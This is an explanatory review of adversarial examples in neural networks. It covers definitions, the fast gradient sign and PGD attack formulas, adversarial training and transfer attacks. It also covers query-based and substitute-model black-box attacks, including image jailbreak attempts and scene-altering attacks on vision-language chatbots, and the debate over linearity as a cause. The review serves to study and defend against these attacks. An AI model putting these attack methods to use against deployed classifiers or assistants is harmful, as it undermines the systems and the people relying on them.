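# Why neural networks have adversarial examples: linearity, overfitting, human perception and the misconceptions about them

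## What an adversarial example is and what an explanation must account for

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model mislabels it, while a person would not change the label. Usually the input is a photograph that a neural network, a program that learns from labelled examples instead of following hand-written rules, identifies correctly. An attacker changes the brightness of its pixels by amounts too small to notice, and the network gives it another label, often with high confidence. Speech-to-text software can also be attacked. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) cites an attack in which the altered recording was 99% similar to the original.

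The networks that fail in this way do well on ordinary test images, in some cases about as well as people, and researchers have disagreed since 2013 about why they fail. They have blamed excessive linearity, overfitting (fitting accidents of the training sample that do not hold for new data), the position of the boundary between classes, the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions, predictive patterns that people do not notice, the crowding of many features into one network, and a mismatch between machine and human perception. The explanation matters in practice because better training should remove a fault in how one network was trained, but a fault in the data would recur in every network that learns from them.

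### How a classifier arrives at a label

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x and returns one label from a fixed list. For an image, x is a list of numbers, each giving the brightness of one pixel in one colour on a scale from 0 to 1. Ordinary image files store 256 levels of brightness, so the smallest step on this scale is 1/255. Most of the evidence comes from three public collections of labelled images: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour pictures in ten classes, such as frog, ship and truck) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, so it consists of 3,072 numbers and can be thought of as a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions.

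A neural network computes its output in layers, using many adjustable numbers called weights. The last layer produces a raw score, or logit, for each class, and the class with the highest logit becomes the label. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities, which people usually read as the model's confidence. For example, logits of 4.0 for cat, 2.5 for dog and −1.0 for ship give the label "cat" with about 81% confidence. If the input changed gradually until the cat and dog logits were equal, any further change in that direction would switch the label to "dog". The points where the label switches form a surface in the input space called the decision boundary.

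Training uses a measure of error called the loss, written L, which rises as the network gives the correct label a lower probability. The gradient of the loss records, for each number that could change, how fast the loss would rise if that number went up a little. During training, those numbers are the weights, and the training program moves them in the direction that lowers the loss. The gradient can also be calculated with the weights fixed and the pixels free to change, which shows whether making each pixel a little brighter would raise or lower the loss. An attacker can use that information to change the image in a way that raises the loss.

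### The formal definition and the human judgement in it

Take an image x with true label y, which the network labels correctly. An adversarial example is a second image x′ = x + δ that meets three conditions:

‖δ‖ ≤ ε, f(x′) ≠ y, and the true label of x′ is still y.

Here δ is the perturbation (the change added to each pixel), ‖δ‖ is its size, and ε is the budget, the largest size allowed. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) expresses the size limit and the change in the model's label in symbols. It states the condition on the true label in words, requiring that a human would still classify the altered input correctly. An attack is untargeted if any wrong label will do, and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one.

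A computer can quickly check the first two conditions but not the last, and asking people to label every altered image is slow and expensive. As Goodfellow (2018) explains in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, benchmarks therefore copy the clean image's label to all nearby images and rely on a budget small enough to keep that label correct.

The assumption does not always hold. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues showed people CIFAR-10 images that had fooled their best network after changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. The study was small, but from people's answers they estimated that the original label no longer fitted roughly 10% of the attacked images. Those images are not adversarial examples by the definition above, but a benchmark that keeps the original labels still counts them as the network's mistakes.

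Some researchers want a wider definition. Goodfellow, who coined the term, now prefers to use it for any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, however large the change. He also treats human labels as the best available approximation to the truth, not the truth itself, because people fall for illusions too. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish changes that nobody could detect from noticeable changes that preserve the content. For example, someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture heavily to get past a copyright filter, and the viewers will not mind. The wider definition is often the relevant one for security, but the dispute about causes is mostly about small perturbations, where the error is hardest to understand.

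### Two measures of size

Researchers mostly measure the size of a perturbation in two ways. The max norm is the largest change to any one pixel value. The Euclidean norm is the straight-line length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

In an image of four pixels, a perturbation of (0.03, −0.03, 0.03, −0.03) has a max norm of 0.03 and a Euclidean norm of 0.06. A perturbation of (0.06, 0, 0, 0), which changes only one pixel, has the same Euclidean norm but a max norm of 0.06. A max-norm limit of 0.03 would therefore allow only the first perturbation, while a Euclidean limit of 0.06 would allow both.

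The two budgets differ much more on real images. The usual max-norm budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.03. An attacker who changes all 3,072 numbers in an image by that much produces a change with a Euclidean length of about 1.74, more than three times the usual Euclidean budget of 0.5. Conversely, a Euclidean budget of 0.5 lets the attacker change a single number by half the full range of brightness, which the max-norm budget rules out.

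Neither norm measures what a person would notice. Goodfellow's case for the max norm rests on a comparison of MNIST digits. In the closest pair from different classes by Euclidean length, a 4 and a 9, the two images lie only 2.83 apart. Random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel leaves a 4 perfectly readable although it has a Euclidean length of 4.8, so the Euclidean norm counts harmless noise as a bigger change than turning one digit into another. Under the max norm the order is the sensible one: 0.3 for the noise, and at least 0.76 between digits of different classes. (He left out the 1s, many of which look like 7s.)

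*DeepFool* (2015) defines a classifier's robustness at a point as the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted label, which is the distance from that point to the nearest decision boundary.

### The discovery, the panda and gradient attacks

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) used a general-purpose optimiser to search for the smallest change to an image, measured by Euclidean distance, that would alter a network's answer. They found one for every image they tried. Battista Biggio and colleagues had published similar gradient-based attacks earlier that year, but Szegedy's group named the phenomenon and brought it to the attention of neural network researchers.

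Their search was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and "sign" keeps only its direction, up or down, for each pixel. The attacker computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues derived the method from an argument about linear models, but it works whether or not that argument is right.

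Their demonstration produced the best-known picture in the field. GoogLeNet, a network trained on ImageNet, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After one gradient step altered the photograph, the network labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. *Convolutional neural networks*, an introduction for radiologists, reprints the images and these figures. The step changed each pixel value by at most 0.007 on GoogLeNet's internal scale. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) and Goodfellow's 2015 list of myths, KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, both point out that this change is too small for an ordinary 8-bit image file to store. The attack changed the more precise numbers that the network takes as input.

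One step is a crude search, because the slopes change as the image moves. The stronger method takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Researchers call it projected gradient descent, or PGD, and Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard:

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

The step size α is smaller than the budget, and "clip" brings any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value back within that limit. With a budget of 8/255, a typical run takes ten steps of 2/255. A pixel increased at every step would move by 20/255 without clipping, but clipping limits the change to 8/255. The search usually starts from a random point within the budget. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the runs ended at different perturbations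 with very similar losses. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better.

### Adversarial training and robust accuracy

The most widely studied defence uses the attack as a teacher. In adversarial training, the training program perturbs each batch of images against the network as it currently stands, keeps the correct labels, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. Then it makes new perturbations against the adjusted network, and so on. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as one nested problem, with θ for the weights:

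minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The trainer minimizes the loss that the attacker tries to maximize. PGD only approximates the attacker's inner maximum, and even that approximation takes a lot of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much as an ordinary one.

To judge the result, researchers report robust accuracy next to ordinary ("clean") accuracy:

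robust accuracy = (test images for which f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε) ÷ (all test images)

Nobody can try every δ for a large network, so researchers measure the share of images that survive the strongest attacks they know. A better attack can only lower that figure. For example, a defence called defensive distillation appeared to cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, until *Towards Evaluating the Robustness* (2016) introduced three new attacks that succeeded against it every time. Some defences only hide the useful gradient from the attacker and leave the decision boundary as close to the images as before. For this reason, the public leaderboard RobustBench tests its entries with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four different attacks.

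### The facts to be explained

Experiments since 2013 have established several regularities. An explanation that fits one or two of them but conflicts with the rest is at best partial.

1. Nearly every trained model has adversarial examples, and has them for most of its inputs. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, trained a ResNet-50, a common image network, in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10. It labelled 94.1% of clean test images correctly, 3.7% under attack with a max-norm budget of 3/255, and 0.7% at 8/255. Depth is not required. Goodfellow and colleagues drove a classifier with no hidden layers to 99.9% error on MNIST with a budget of 0.25, a visible change that leaves the digits easy to read.

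2. Random noise of the same size is mostly harmless. Szegedy and colleagues made perturbations averaging about 0.06 per pixel that gave 100% error on the network they targeted. Random noise of that size gave 2.2%, against about 2% on clean images. Practice with noise hardly helps a network against an attack, either. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on randomly perturbed digits, and these still mislabelled 86% to 90% of adversarial ones, compared with 89.4% for a network without such training.

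3. The perturbations look like noise to people. Even for a simple model that separates 3s from 7s, Goodfellow and colleagues found that the most damaging perturbation had no recognisable connection with either digit. The impression weakens when many networks contribute: in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), averaging the perturbations that different networks yield for one image brought out recognisable shapes, such as a frog.

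4. Perturbations transfer, meaning that one made for a given model often fools another. Szegedy and colleagues saw this between networks of different design and between networks whose training sets had no images in common. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) went further with a single fixed perturbation that fools a network on most natural images and also works on other networks. Transfer has limits, however. Crawford and colleagues found that at very small budgets many perturbations fool the network under attack and leave copies trained from other random starting points almost unaffected.

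5. Adversarial training helps, but only in part. It raised the ResNet-50 of Crawford and colleagues from 0.7% to 61.6% robust accuracy at 8/255, while clean accuracy fell from 94.1% to 87.8%. Mądry and colleagues had reached 46% on CIFAR-10 in 2017. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, went through the 98 defended models that RobustBench lists for the same budget and found a mean of 53.44%. The most robust reached 75.28%, with 93.6% on clean images, where the best undefended model scores 99.5%. Cheaper versions of the procedure do less well: in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), a small network trained with a fast variant reached 50.45%.

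6. Models trained only on mislabelled adversarial examples still learn something true. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, took each CIFAR-10 training image, perturbed it until an ordinary network gave it some target label, and filed it under that label. A dog that the network now called a cat went into the new training set as a cat, though to any person it was still a dog. They then trained a fresh network on this collection and tested it on untouched images with their correct labels. Guessing would score 10%. The new network scored 63.3% when the target labels were random, and 43.7% when a fixed rule moved every class to another, so that all dogs, say, carried the same wrong label. Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

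## Popular misconceptions and how the 2015 corrections have held up

Popular accounts of the discovery appeared within months. Bi (2014), in *Does Deep Learning Have Deep Flaws?*, described networks' "blind spots" on the data-science site KDnuggets, imagined them in banking and security systems, and asked whether our own brains had them too. As press coverage grew, Zachary Lipton, then a doctoral student at the University of California, San Diego, replied on the same site with *(Deep Learning's Deep Flaws)'s Deep Flaws*. He thought the reports were unfair to deep learning, because nearly every learning method fails against someone who picks inputs to defeat it. He also doubted the threat, arguing that an attacker would need the model itself to doctor an image precisely, and that a spammer was unlikely to get hold of Google's filter.

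Yoshua Bengio and his former student Ian Goodfellow joined the discussion in the comments on KDnuggets. The site's editor, Gregory Piatetsky, thought the exchange was hard to find there and asked Goodfellow to expand on it. Goodfellow's 2015 article listed eight myths about adversarial examples and answered each.

| The myth | Goodfellow's correction in 2015 | How it stands in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
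| Adversarial examples do not matter, because they do not occur in practice | They rarely arise by chance, but an attacker can make them. Training against them also improves accuracy on ordinary inputs | Researchers have beaten products in use, but evidence of criminals doing so with gradients is scarce. The accuracy gain did not last |
| Deep learning is more vulnerable than other methods | Every kind of model he tested was vulnerable. Adversarially trained deep networks resisted best | Holds |
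| The extreme non-linearity of deep networks is the cause | Deep networks behave too linearly | Disputed as a general cause |
| They are hard to find and sit in small pockets | Networks mislabel most arbitrary points. One took about 70% of noise images for horses | Right about arbitrary inputs, but small random changes to a photograph are mostly harmless |
| The best we can do is spot them and refuse to answer | Refusal beats a wrong label, but the attacker still gains. The goal should be the right label | Sound as a research goal, too dismissive of systems that can pass doubtful cases to people |
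| An attacker needs access to the model | An attacker can train another model and reuse the perturbations that fool it | Holds, though access still helps |
| Standard regularisation (methods that discourage overfitting) would solve the problem | Several such methods failed | Largely holds |
| Nobody knows whether the human brain makes similar mistakes | People do not fall for the same examples, which would otherwise look like optical illusions | Too strong: some perturbations mislead people who see an image only briefly |

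### Other learning methods

Lipton was right that adversarial examples are not limited to deep learning. His example was logistic regression, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. In a model with thousands of inputs, an attacker can change one with a large weight and leave the rest alone. A decision tree, which sorts inputs by a series of yes-or-no questions, can go wrong when a single answer changes near the end of the series.

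Goodfellow had found adversarial examples for other methods too, including nearest neighbour, perhaps the simplest. It gives an image the label of the most similar training image, so an attacker only has to change the image until the closest training image belongs to another class. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* had already shown the weakness in linear models, and *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet* demonstrated it with photographs. That post attributes the public's belief that only deep networks are vulnerable to researchers mostly publishing results for deep networks and images, because "pictures are fun to look at".

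By 2018 Goodfellow could also cite experiments in which perturbations made to fool one method also fooled very different ones, including decision trees and support vector machines (classifiers that look for the widest gap between two classes). Practitioners often combine many trees and let them vote, so an attacker has to change enough of the votes, but voting does not move any tree's cut-off points further from the data. Goodfellow had tried a similar remedy, averaging the answers of several models, without success.

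The other half of Goodfellow's correction, that adversarially trained deep networks resist adversarial examples best, had weaker support in 2015 than it has now. He later acknowledged that the early networks were trained against the one-step attack and resisted it, but failed against attacks that used more computation. Only training against PGD produced lasting gains.

### Attacks without access to the model

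Lipton's claim about access was wrong when he made it, because Szegedy's group had already shown that perturbations transfer between networks. Goodfellow drew the practical conclusion that an attacker can train a stand-in model, find perturbations that fool it, and try them on the target.

Lipton had granted that a spammer can send test messages and see which ones get through, and that kind of access turned out to be very useful to attackers. An article in Communications of the ACM describes how Nicolas Papernot and colleagues sent 800 queries to each of two hosted image classifiers and then fooled them 96% and 89% of the time. Attackers who cannot send any queries do better if they design their perturbations against several substitute models. In an experiment that Goodfellow reproduces, perturbations made against four ImageNet networks reduced a fifth network's accuracy to between 0% and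 6%. The perturbations were fairly large, typically about 17 of the 256 brightness levels.

It was less clear whether adversarial examples would also transfer between models that read both images and text, such as those behind today's chatbots. The largest negative result comes from Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. They looked for pictures that would make a model comply with many kinds of harmful requests, and tried them on more than 40 models. Every picture worked on the model or models it was made for, but almost none worked on any other model, even if it shared the component that processes images. Pictures transferred well only when the researchers attacked eight close relatives of the target at once.

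Attackers have had far more success with a more modest aim, altering a picture so that the model describes a different scene. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) reports success rates above 90% against OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1, without access to any of them. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the same group's improved version on newer models. It succeeded 60% of the time on GPT-6 Astra, 61% on GPT-6.1 Sol and 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) reached 93% on GPT-5, 81% on Gemini 3.5 Flash and 64% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 without querying any of them. Older transfer attacks mostly stayed below 10% on the same three models.

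In both 2026 papers, these percentages are for attacks that may change each pixel by up to 16/255, twice the usual limit for CIFAR-10. At 4/255, every attack that Zhao and colleagues tried was weak on the two GPT-6 models. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also score generously, counting an attack as a success when a language model rates the description as similar enough to the intended scene. When the description had to cover all three of the scene's keywords, the rates were only 19%, 16% and 10%. The attacks reliably change a model's description of an image, but the new description often matches only the gist of what the attacker wanted.

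Access to the target model still helps attackers. In *ADVEDM* (2025), the success of two attack methods fell by roughly 20% and 30% when the attackers lost their partial knowledge of the target. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy gained four to six percentage points by querying the target first. Goodfellow was right that an attacker can attack a model without access to it, but how well the attack works depends on the goal, the budget and how closely the substitute models resemble the target.

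### Whether real attackers use them

Goodfellow answered the first myth by arguing that some people, such as spammers, have a reason to make adversarial examples. He did not cite a case, and later researchers had trouble finding any. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues concluded that actual attackers use simple tactics. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples.

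Apruzzese and colleagues also obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing pages, the fake websites that steal passwords. In July 2022, the company's detector was unsure about some 9,000 pages. They reported in a 2023 talk that most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, they found tricks that people had known for decades.

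Attackers usually have easier methods. Gilmer and colleagues point out that someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, and that authors of malware (harmful software) can rewrite as much of their code as they like. They looked for a real product whose attacker would need a change that nobody could see, and found no compelling example. Even lists of supposedly real attacks include demonstrations. In their 2023 preprint, *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris drew their cases mainly from a catalogue kept by MITRE, an American research organisation. They note that academics carried out some of these attacks without malice, so it is unclear who would carry out such attacks maliciously. As recently as May 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* repeated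 that there was no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade network intrusion detection.

A lack of reports is weak evidence, since victims may not know how an attacker got through or may not publish what they find. There is also now a clear demonstration on a major product, Gmail, which uses a neural network to identify the type of each attached file and send it to the right malware scanner. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) altered a few bytes of malicious files so that this network misidentified them in 90% of cases. With Google's permission, they showed that such files could get past the whole system. Google then deployed a hardened version, against which a well-resourced attacker succeeded only 20% of the time, even when changing several times as many bytes. Here the easiest way in was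 an adversarial example, because misleading the sorting network took less work than hiding the malware from a specialised scanner.

Goodfellow's second reason has held up worse. He wrote that training a network to resist attacks lowers its error rate on ordinary inputs, and his evidence was a record result on MNIST. In 2018 Goodfellow himself described the improvement as temporary, and observed that the strongest defences tend to reduce accuracy on clean images. A company therefore has to ask whether it faces enough attacks to justify the loss. Raff and colleagues put the break-even point, when all errors cost the same, at

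p · A = z

where p is the share of inputs that are attacks, A is the ordinary model's accuracy and z is the accuracy given up for robustness. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth having, before counting the extra cost of training it.

The formula is biased toward the robust model, because it assumes that attacks cause no more errors in that model than ordinary inputs do. The ResNet-50 that Crawford and colleagues trained is a more realistic case. Adversarial training lowered its clean accuracy by 6.3 points and raised its accuracy under attack by 60.9 points, so the training is worthwhile only if more than about 9% of the images are attacks. If a successful attack does ten times the damage of an ordinary mistake, the threshold drops to about 1%. Fraud detection may well exceed that threshold, but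 a program that sorts holiday photographs almost certainly does not. Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should put their effort into the system around the model.

### Refusing suspicious inputs

Goodfellow based his case against refusal on argument rather than experiment. He reasoned that a correct answer is possible because people label adversarial images correctly, and that a spammer still gains something when a filter leaves a message unclassified. How much refusal helps an attacker depends on what happens next. A mail service can hold a doubtful message for inspection, but a self-driving car that leaves a stop sign unclassified must still either brake or keep going.

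Refusal also requires a way to recognise the attack. Gilmer and colleagues explain that this is fairly easy if the attacker has to move first, because the defender can then collect examples of the attack and train a detector on them. It is much harder if the attacker can study the finished detector and search for inputs that fool both it and the classifier. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner broke many published detectors this way.

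Refusal has nonetheless proved more useful in practice than the 2015 article suggests. The security company that supplied the phishing data had human experts examine the pages its detector was unsure about. Apruzzese and colleagues also describe Facebook's spam defence, which combines learned models with other checks in several layers. The early layers are meant to stop large-scale attacks, such as repeated probing, and the final verdict is not immediate, which makes it harder for spammers to learn from each attempt. Human review costs money, but such arrangements can protect a system whose individual models remain easy to fool.

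Usually nobody checks a chatbot's answers, and so far chatbots have made little use of the signs of tampering they detect. Zhao and colleagues tested o3, an OpenAI model that can reason about images before it answers. It sometimes mentioned odd visual artefacts in the altered pictures, but its final answer still matched the scene the attacker had chosen, and the attack succeeded 98% of the time.

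### Simplifications in later explainers

Some of the confusion that Goodfellow tried to clear up returned in later articles for practitioners. *When DNNs go wrong* (2017) begins its discussion of adversarial examples with fooling images, which look like meaningless patterns to people but receive a confident label. Goodfellow had distinguished the two because a fooling image has no correct class. The distinction matters for any explanation, since a model might mislabel nonsense simply because it has never seen anything like it, whereas an adversarial example lies very close to a photograph that the model gets right.

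KDnuggets' *Breaking neural networks with adversarial attacks* (2019) retells the panda example and describes the perturbation as tiny "noise", although random noise of the same size rarely changes a label. It adds that adversarial examples "don't depend much on the specific deep neural network", which is too sweeping because they often fail to transfer between networks. Communications of the ACM is more careful about transfer and quotes Papernot's remark that a small success rate can be enough for an attacker. But it also calls optical illusions the adversarial examples of human vision. Illusions show only that people make visual mistakes too, and Goodfellow had used the comparison to argue that people and networks make different ones.

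## The view that networks are too linear

The first explanation of adversarial examples was that networks are not linear enough. A function is linear if equal steps in the same direction always change its output by the same amount. Deep networks can behave far less regularly, and Szegedy and colleagues suspected that this left "pockets" of wrong answers scattered through the input space. These pockets would be so rare that test images almost never fell into one, but every test image would have one nearby.

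They compared the pockets to the rational numbers, or fractions such as 1/3. A randomly chosen number is almost certain not to be a fraction, but there are fractions as close to it as anyone likes. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, turned the comparison into a classifier that sorts numbers into positive and negative but gets every fraction wrong. It would pass any test on randomly chosen numbers, but an attacker could still fool it with a tiny change. Tanay and Griffin point out that the comparison does not explain why training would produce such a strange rule.

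Szegedy's group also had a result that extreme nonlinearity could not explain. Changes averaging 0.062 per pixel made a linear classifier fail on every MNIST training digit. A network with two hidden layers failed after changes averaging 0.058, so the nonlinear layers made hardly any difference.

### Many small changes that add up

A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Their argument starts with a linear classifier for two classes. It multiplies each of the n inputs by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and chooses the class by the sign of the total:

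score(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b = w·x + b

A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. If the attacker may change each input by at most ε, the most effective plan is to raise every input that has a positive weight by ε and lower every input that has a negative weight by ε. In symbols, δ = ε · sign(w). Each input then adds ε|wᵢ| to the score, and the total shift is

w·δ = ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn

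where m is the average size of a weight. The budget ε stays the same as the number of inputs grows, but the shift grows in proportion to n.

A typical ImageNet network takes photographs of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, which makes 150,528 inputs. Suppose a linear classifier has that many inputs and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. If an attacker changes each input by 0.007, the amount used on the panda, each change moves the score by only 0.00007, but together they move it by about 10.5 when they all push it the same way. If the attacker chose the direction of each change at random, most of the changes would cancel out, and the score would typically shift by 0.00007 × √150,528, or about 0.03.

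If the clean score is −5, the logistic function gives the positive class a probability of 0.7%. The attack raises that to 99.6%, while the random change leaves it at 0.7%.

The calculation explains why random noise is mostly harmless without assuming that adversarial examples lie in small pockets. The network gives the wrong answer everywhere beyond a flat boundary, a region that may be half of the space. A random change to an image is almost parallel to that boundary, so it barely moves the image closer to it.

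Goodfellow and colleagues called the effect "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding messages in pictures. The classifier responds to a faint pattern that matches its weights, however strong the rest of the picture is. They considered this response irrational for digital photographs, because an 8-bit file discards differences smaller than 1/255.

### From linear models to deep networks

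Deep networks are nonlinear, but their designers keep many of the parts close to linear because that makes training easier. The most common unit, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A maxout unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. A network built from either kind computes a function made of many linear pieces joined at their edges. Some other networks use units with an S-shaped response, and practitioners tune these units to stay mostly on the straight middle part of the S.

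If a network is nearly linear around an image, its gradient there can be used in place of the weights w. Using the gradient of the loss this way gives the fast gradient sign method. For a linear classifier with two classes, this single step is the most damaging perturbation within the size limit. For a deep network, the step is only as good as the linear approximation, and Goodfellow and colleagues took the method's success as evidence that the approximation is good.

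| Model | Images and budget | Error under attack | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax classifier (no hidden layers) | MNIST, 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST, 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10, 0.1 on rescaled pixel values | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Radial-basis network | MNIST, 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

The radial-basis network, the strongly nonlinear model in the comparison, compares an image with a stored centre for each class, and its confidence falls rapidly with distance from the centre. The attack still made it misclassify more than half the images, but its average confidence dropped from 60.6% on clean images to almost zero on the attacked images it got wrong. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that nonlinear models can resist attack and that researchers had chosen linear ones because they are easy to train.

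This was weak evidence that adding nonlinearity would be a remedy. Radial-basis networks generalise poorly, and when the group built deeper models with enough similar nonlinearity to resist the attack, the models failed to fit even their training data. The attack also used a single gradient step, which works least well on strongly curved functions, so the 55.4% error rate may understate how easy the network was to fool.

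Goodfellow and colleagues examined linearity directly by adding varying amounts of the attack direction to a picture of a 4 and plotting the maxout network's ten logits. The curves consisted of long straight pieces, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of perturbation sizes. Goodfellow's article for KDnuggets includes a similar plot for a photograph of a car, with the perturbation multiplied by factors from −10 to 10.

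The plots are weaker evidence for linearity than they look. Goodfellow describes the car's logits as linear "far from the data", but this is true of any network made of ReLU or maxout units. Such a network is piecewise linear with a finite number of pieces, so a straight path eventually enters a piece it never leaves, and the logits are exactly linear from there on. An attack stays close to the image, where the path may still have many pieces to cross.

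The plots do count against the pockets hypothesis, and newer measurements strengthen that case. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched for the nearest boundary point to each of 100 CIFAR-10 images, then for the nearest one in a direction at right angles to the first, and so on. In an ordinarily trained network, the perturbations were still hard to notice after 50 such directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly with each new direction, and in most cases the boundary was also close in the directions between them. The wrong answers near an image therefore form large connected regions. But the study also found that the boundaries around those regions curve, so errors can be widespread without the network being linear.

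### Tanay and Griffin's objections

Tanay and Griffin agreed that linear models can have adversarial examples but denied that linearity and high dimension explain them. They first objected that the shift εmn leaves out the size of the clean score, w·x. If the weights and pixels keep the same typical values as the image grows, w·x also grows in proportion to n, so the shift doesn't grow relative to the score.

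They tested this on MNIST 3s and 7s, which they enlarged from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, multiplying the number of inputs by 51. They added a little noise to both versions and trained a linear support vector machine on each. Both machines misclassified 2.7% of clean digits. Fooling them on 99% of the digits took a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Spread evenly over the image, either perturbation changes each pixel by about 0.16, so the extra inputs had not made the attack any easier.

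Tanay and Griffin also constructed a problem on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Every image is 100 by 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half. The right half is black in one class and white in the other. After training, their linear classifier had weights near zero on the left and roughly equal weights on the right. To change the classification of a black image, an attacker has to turn the black half grey and then lighter still, and a person would also see the image move from one class to the other.

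Tanay and Griffin's remaining objection was that attacks on linear digit classifiers are unlike the attack on the panda image. A change of 0.25 per pixel is plainly visible, and they considered it meaningful because the weights resemble the average image of a 3 minus the average image of a 7. Goodfellow and colleagues had looked at much the same pattern and seen no recognisable connection with either digit. Tanay and Griffin thought that such attacks could not explain why a deep network fails on changes that nobody can see.

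### When a small change is enough

A simple condition settles most of this dispute. The attack shifts the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so the label flips when that shift is larger than the clean score:

ε > |w·x + b| ÷ (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

If b is zero, the right-hand side is the absolute value of a weighted average of the pixel values, with negatively weighted pixels counted as negative. It is small when the positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. For example, with four pixels weighted (1, −1, 1, −1), an image with values (0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0.15) has a score of 0.05, and a change of just over 0.0125 per pixel can flip its label. An image with values (0.9, 0.1, 0.8, 0.2) has a score of 1.4, so flipping its label takes a change of more than 0.35 per pixel.

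If we make each picture twice as large by copying every pixel and its weight, the score and the sum of the weights both double, so the thresholds remain 0.0125 and 0.35. Tanay and Griffin's enlarged digits are close to this case, because interpolation fills the larger image with values that the smaller one already contained. They were right that extra pixels do not by themselves make a classifier easier to fool.

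Goodfellow's argument works when the added inputs make largely independent contributions to the score. These contributions partly cancel, so the clean score typically grows only with the square root of n, while the sum of the weights grows with n. The threshold then falls as 1/√n, so with 51 times as many inputs, the attacker would need a change only about one-seventh as large. In the example with 150,528 inputs, a clean score of 5 gives a threshold of about 0.0033, which is less than one step of brightness in an 8-bit file, while a clean score of 500 would give 0.33.

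The half-noise images are the opposite extreme. All 5,000 relevant pixels are evidence for the same class, so their contributions do not cancel, and the threshold is 0.5, halfway from black to white. High dimension does not help the attacker here. This example contradicts the statement by Goodfellow and colleagues that linear behaviour in high-dimensional spaces is sufficient to cause adversarial examples, but not their weaker statement that a linear model "can" have them if it has enough inputs.

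Real networks and photographs lie somewhere between these extremes. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that in many standard designs, the sum of the absolute gradients at the start of training grows with the square root of the number of inputs. This is slower than the proportional growth that Goodfellow's formula, εmn, would suggest, because designers give networks with more inputs smaller starting weights to keep the scores at a similar size. For trained networks, *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) reports that attacks get easier as image resolution rises.

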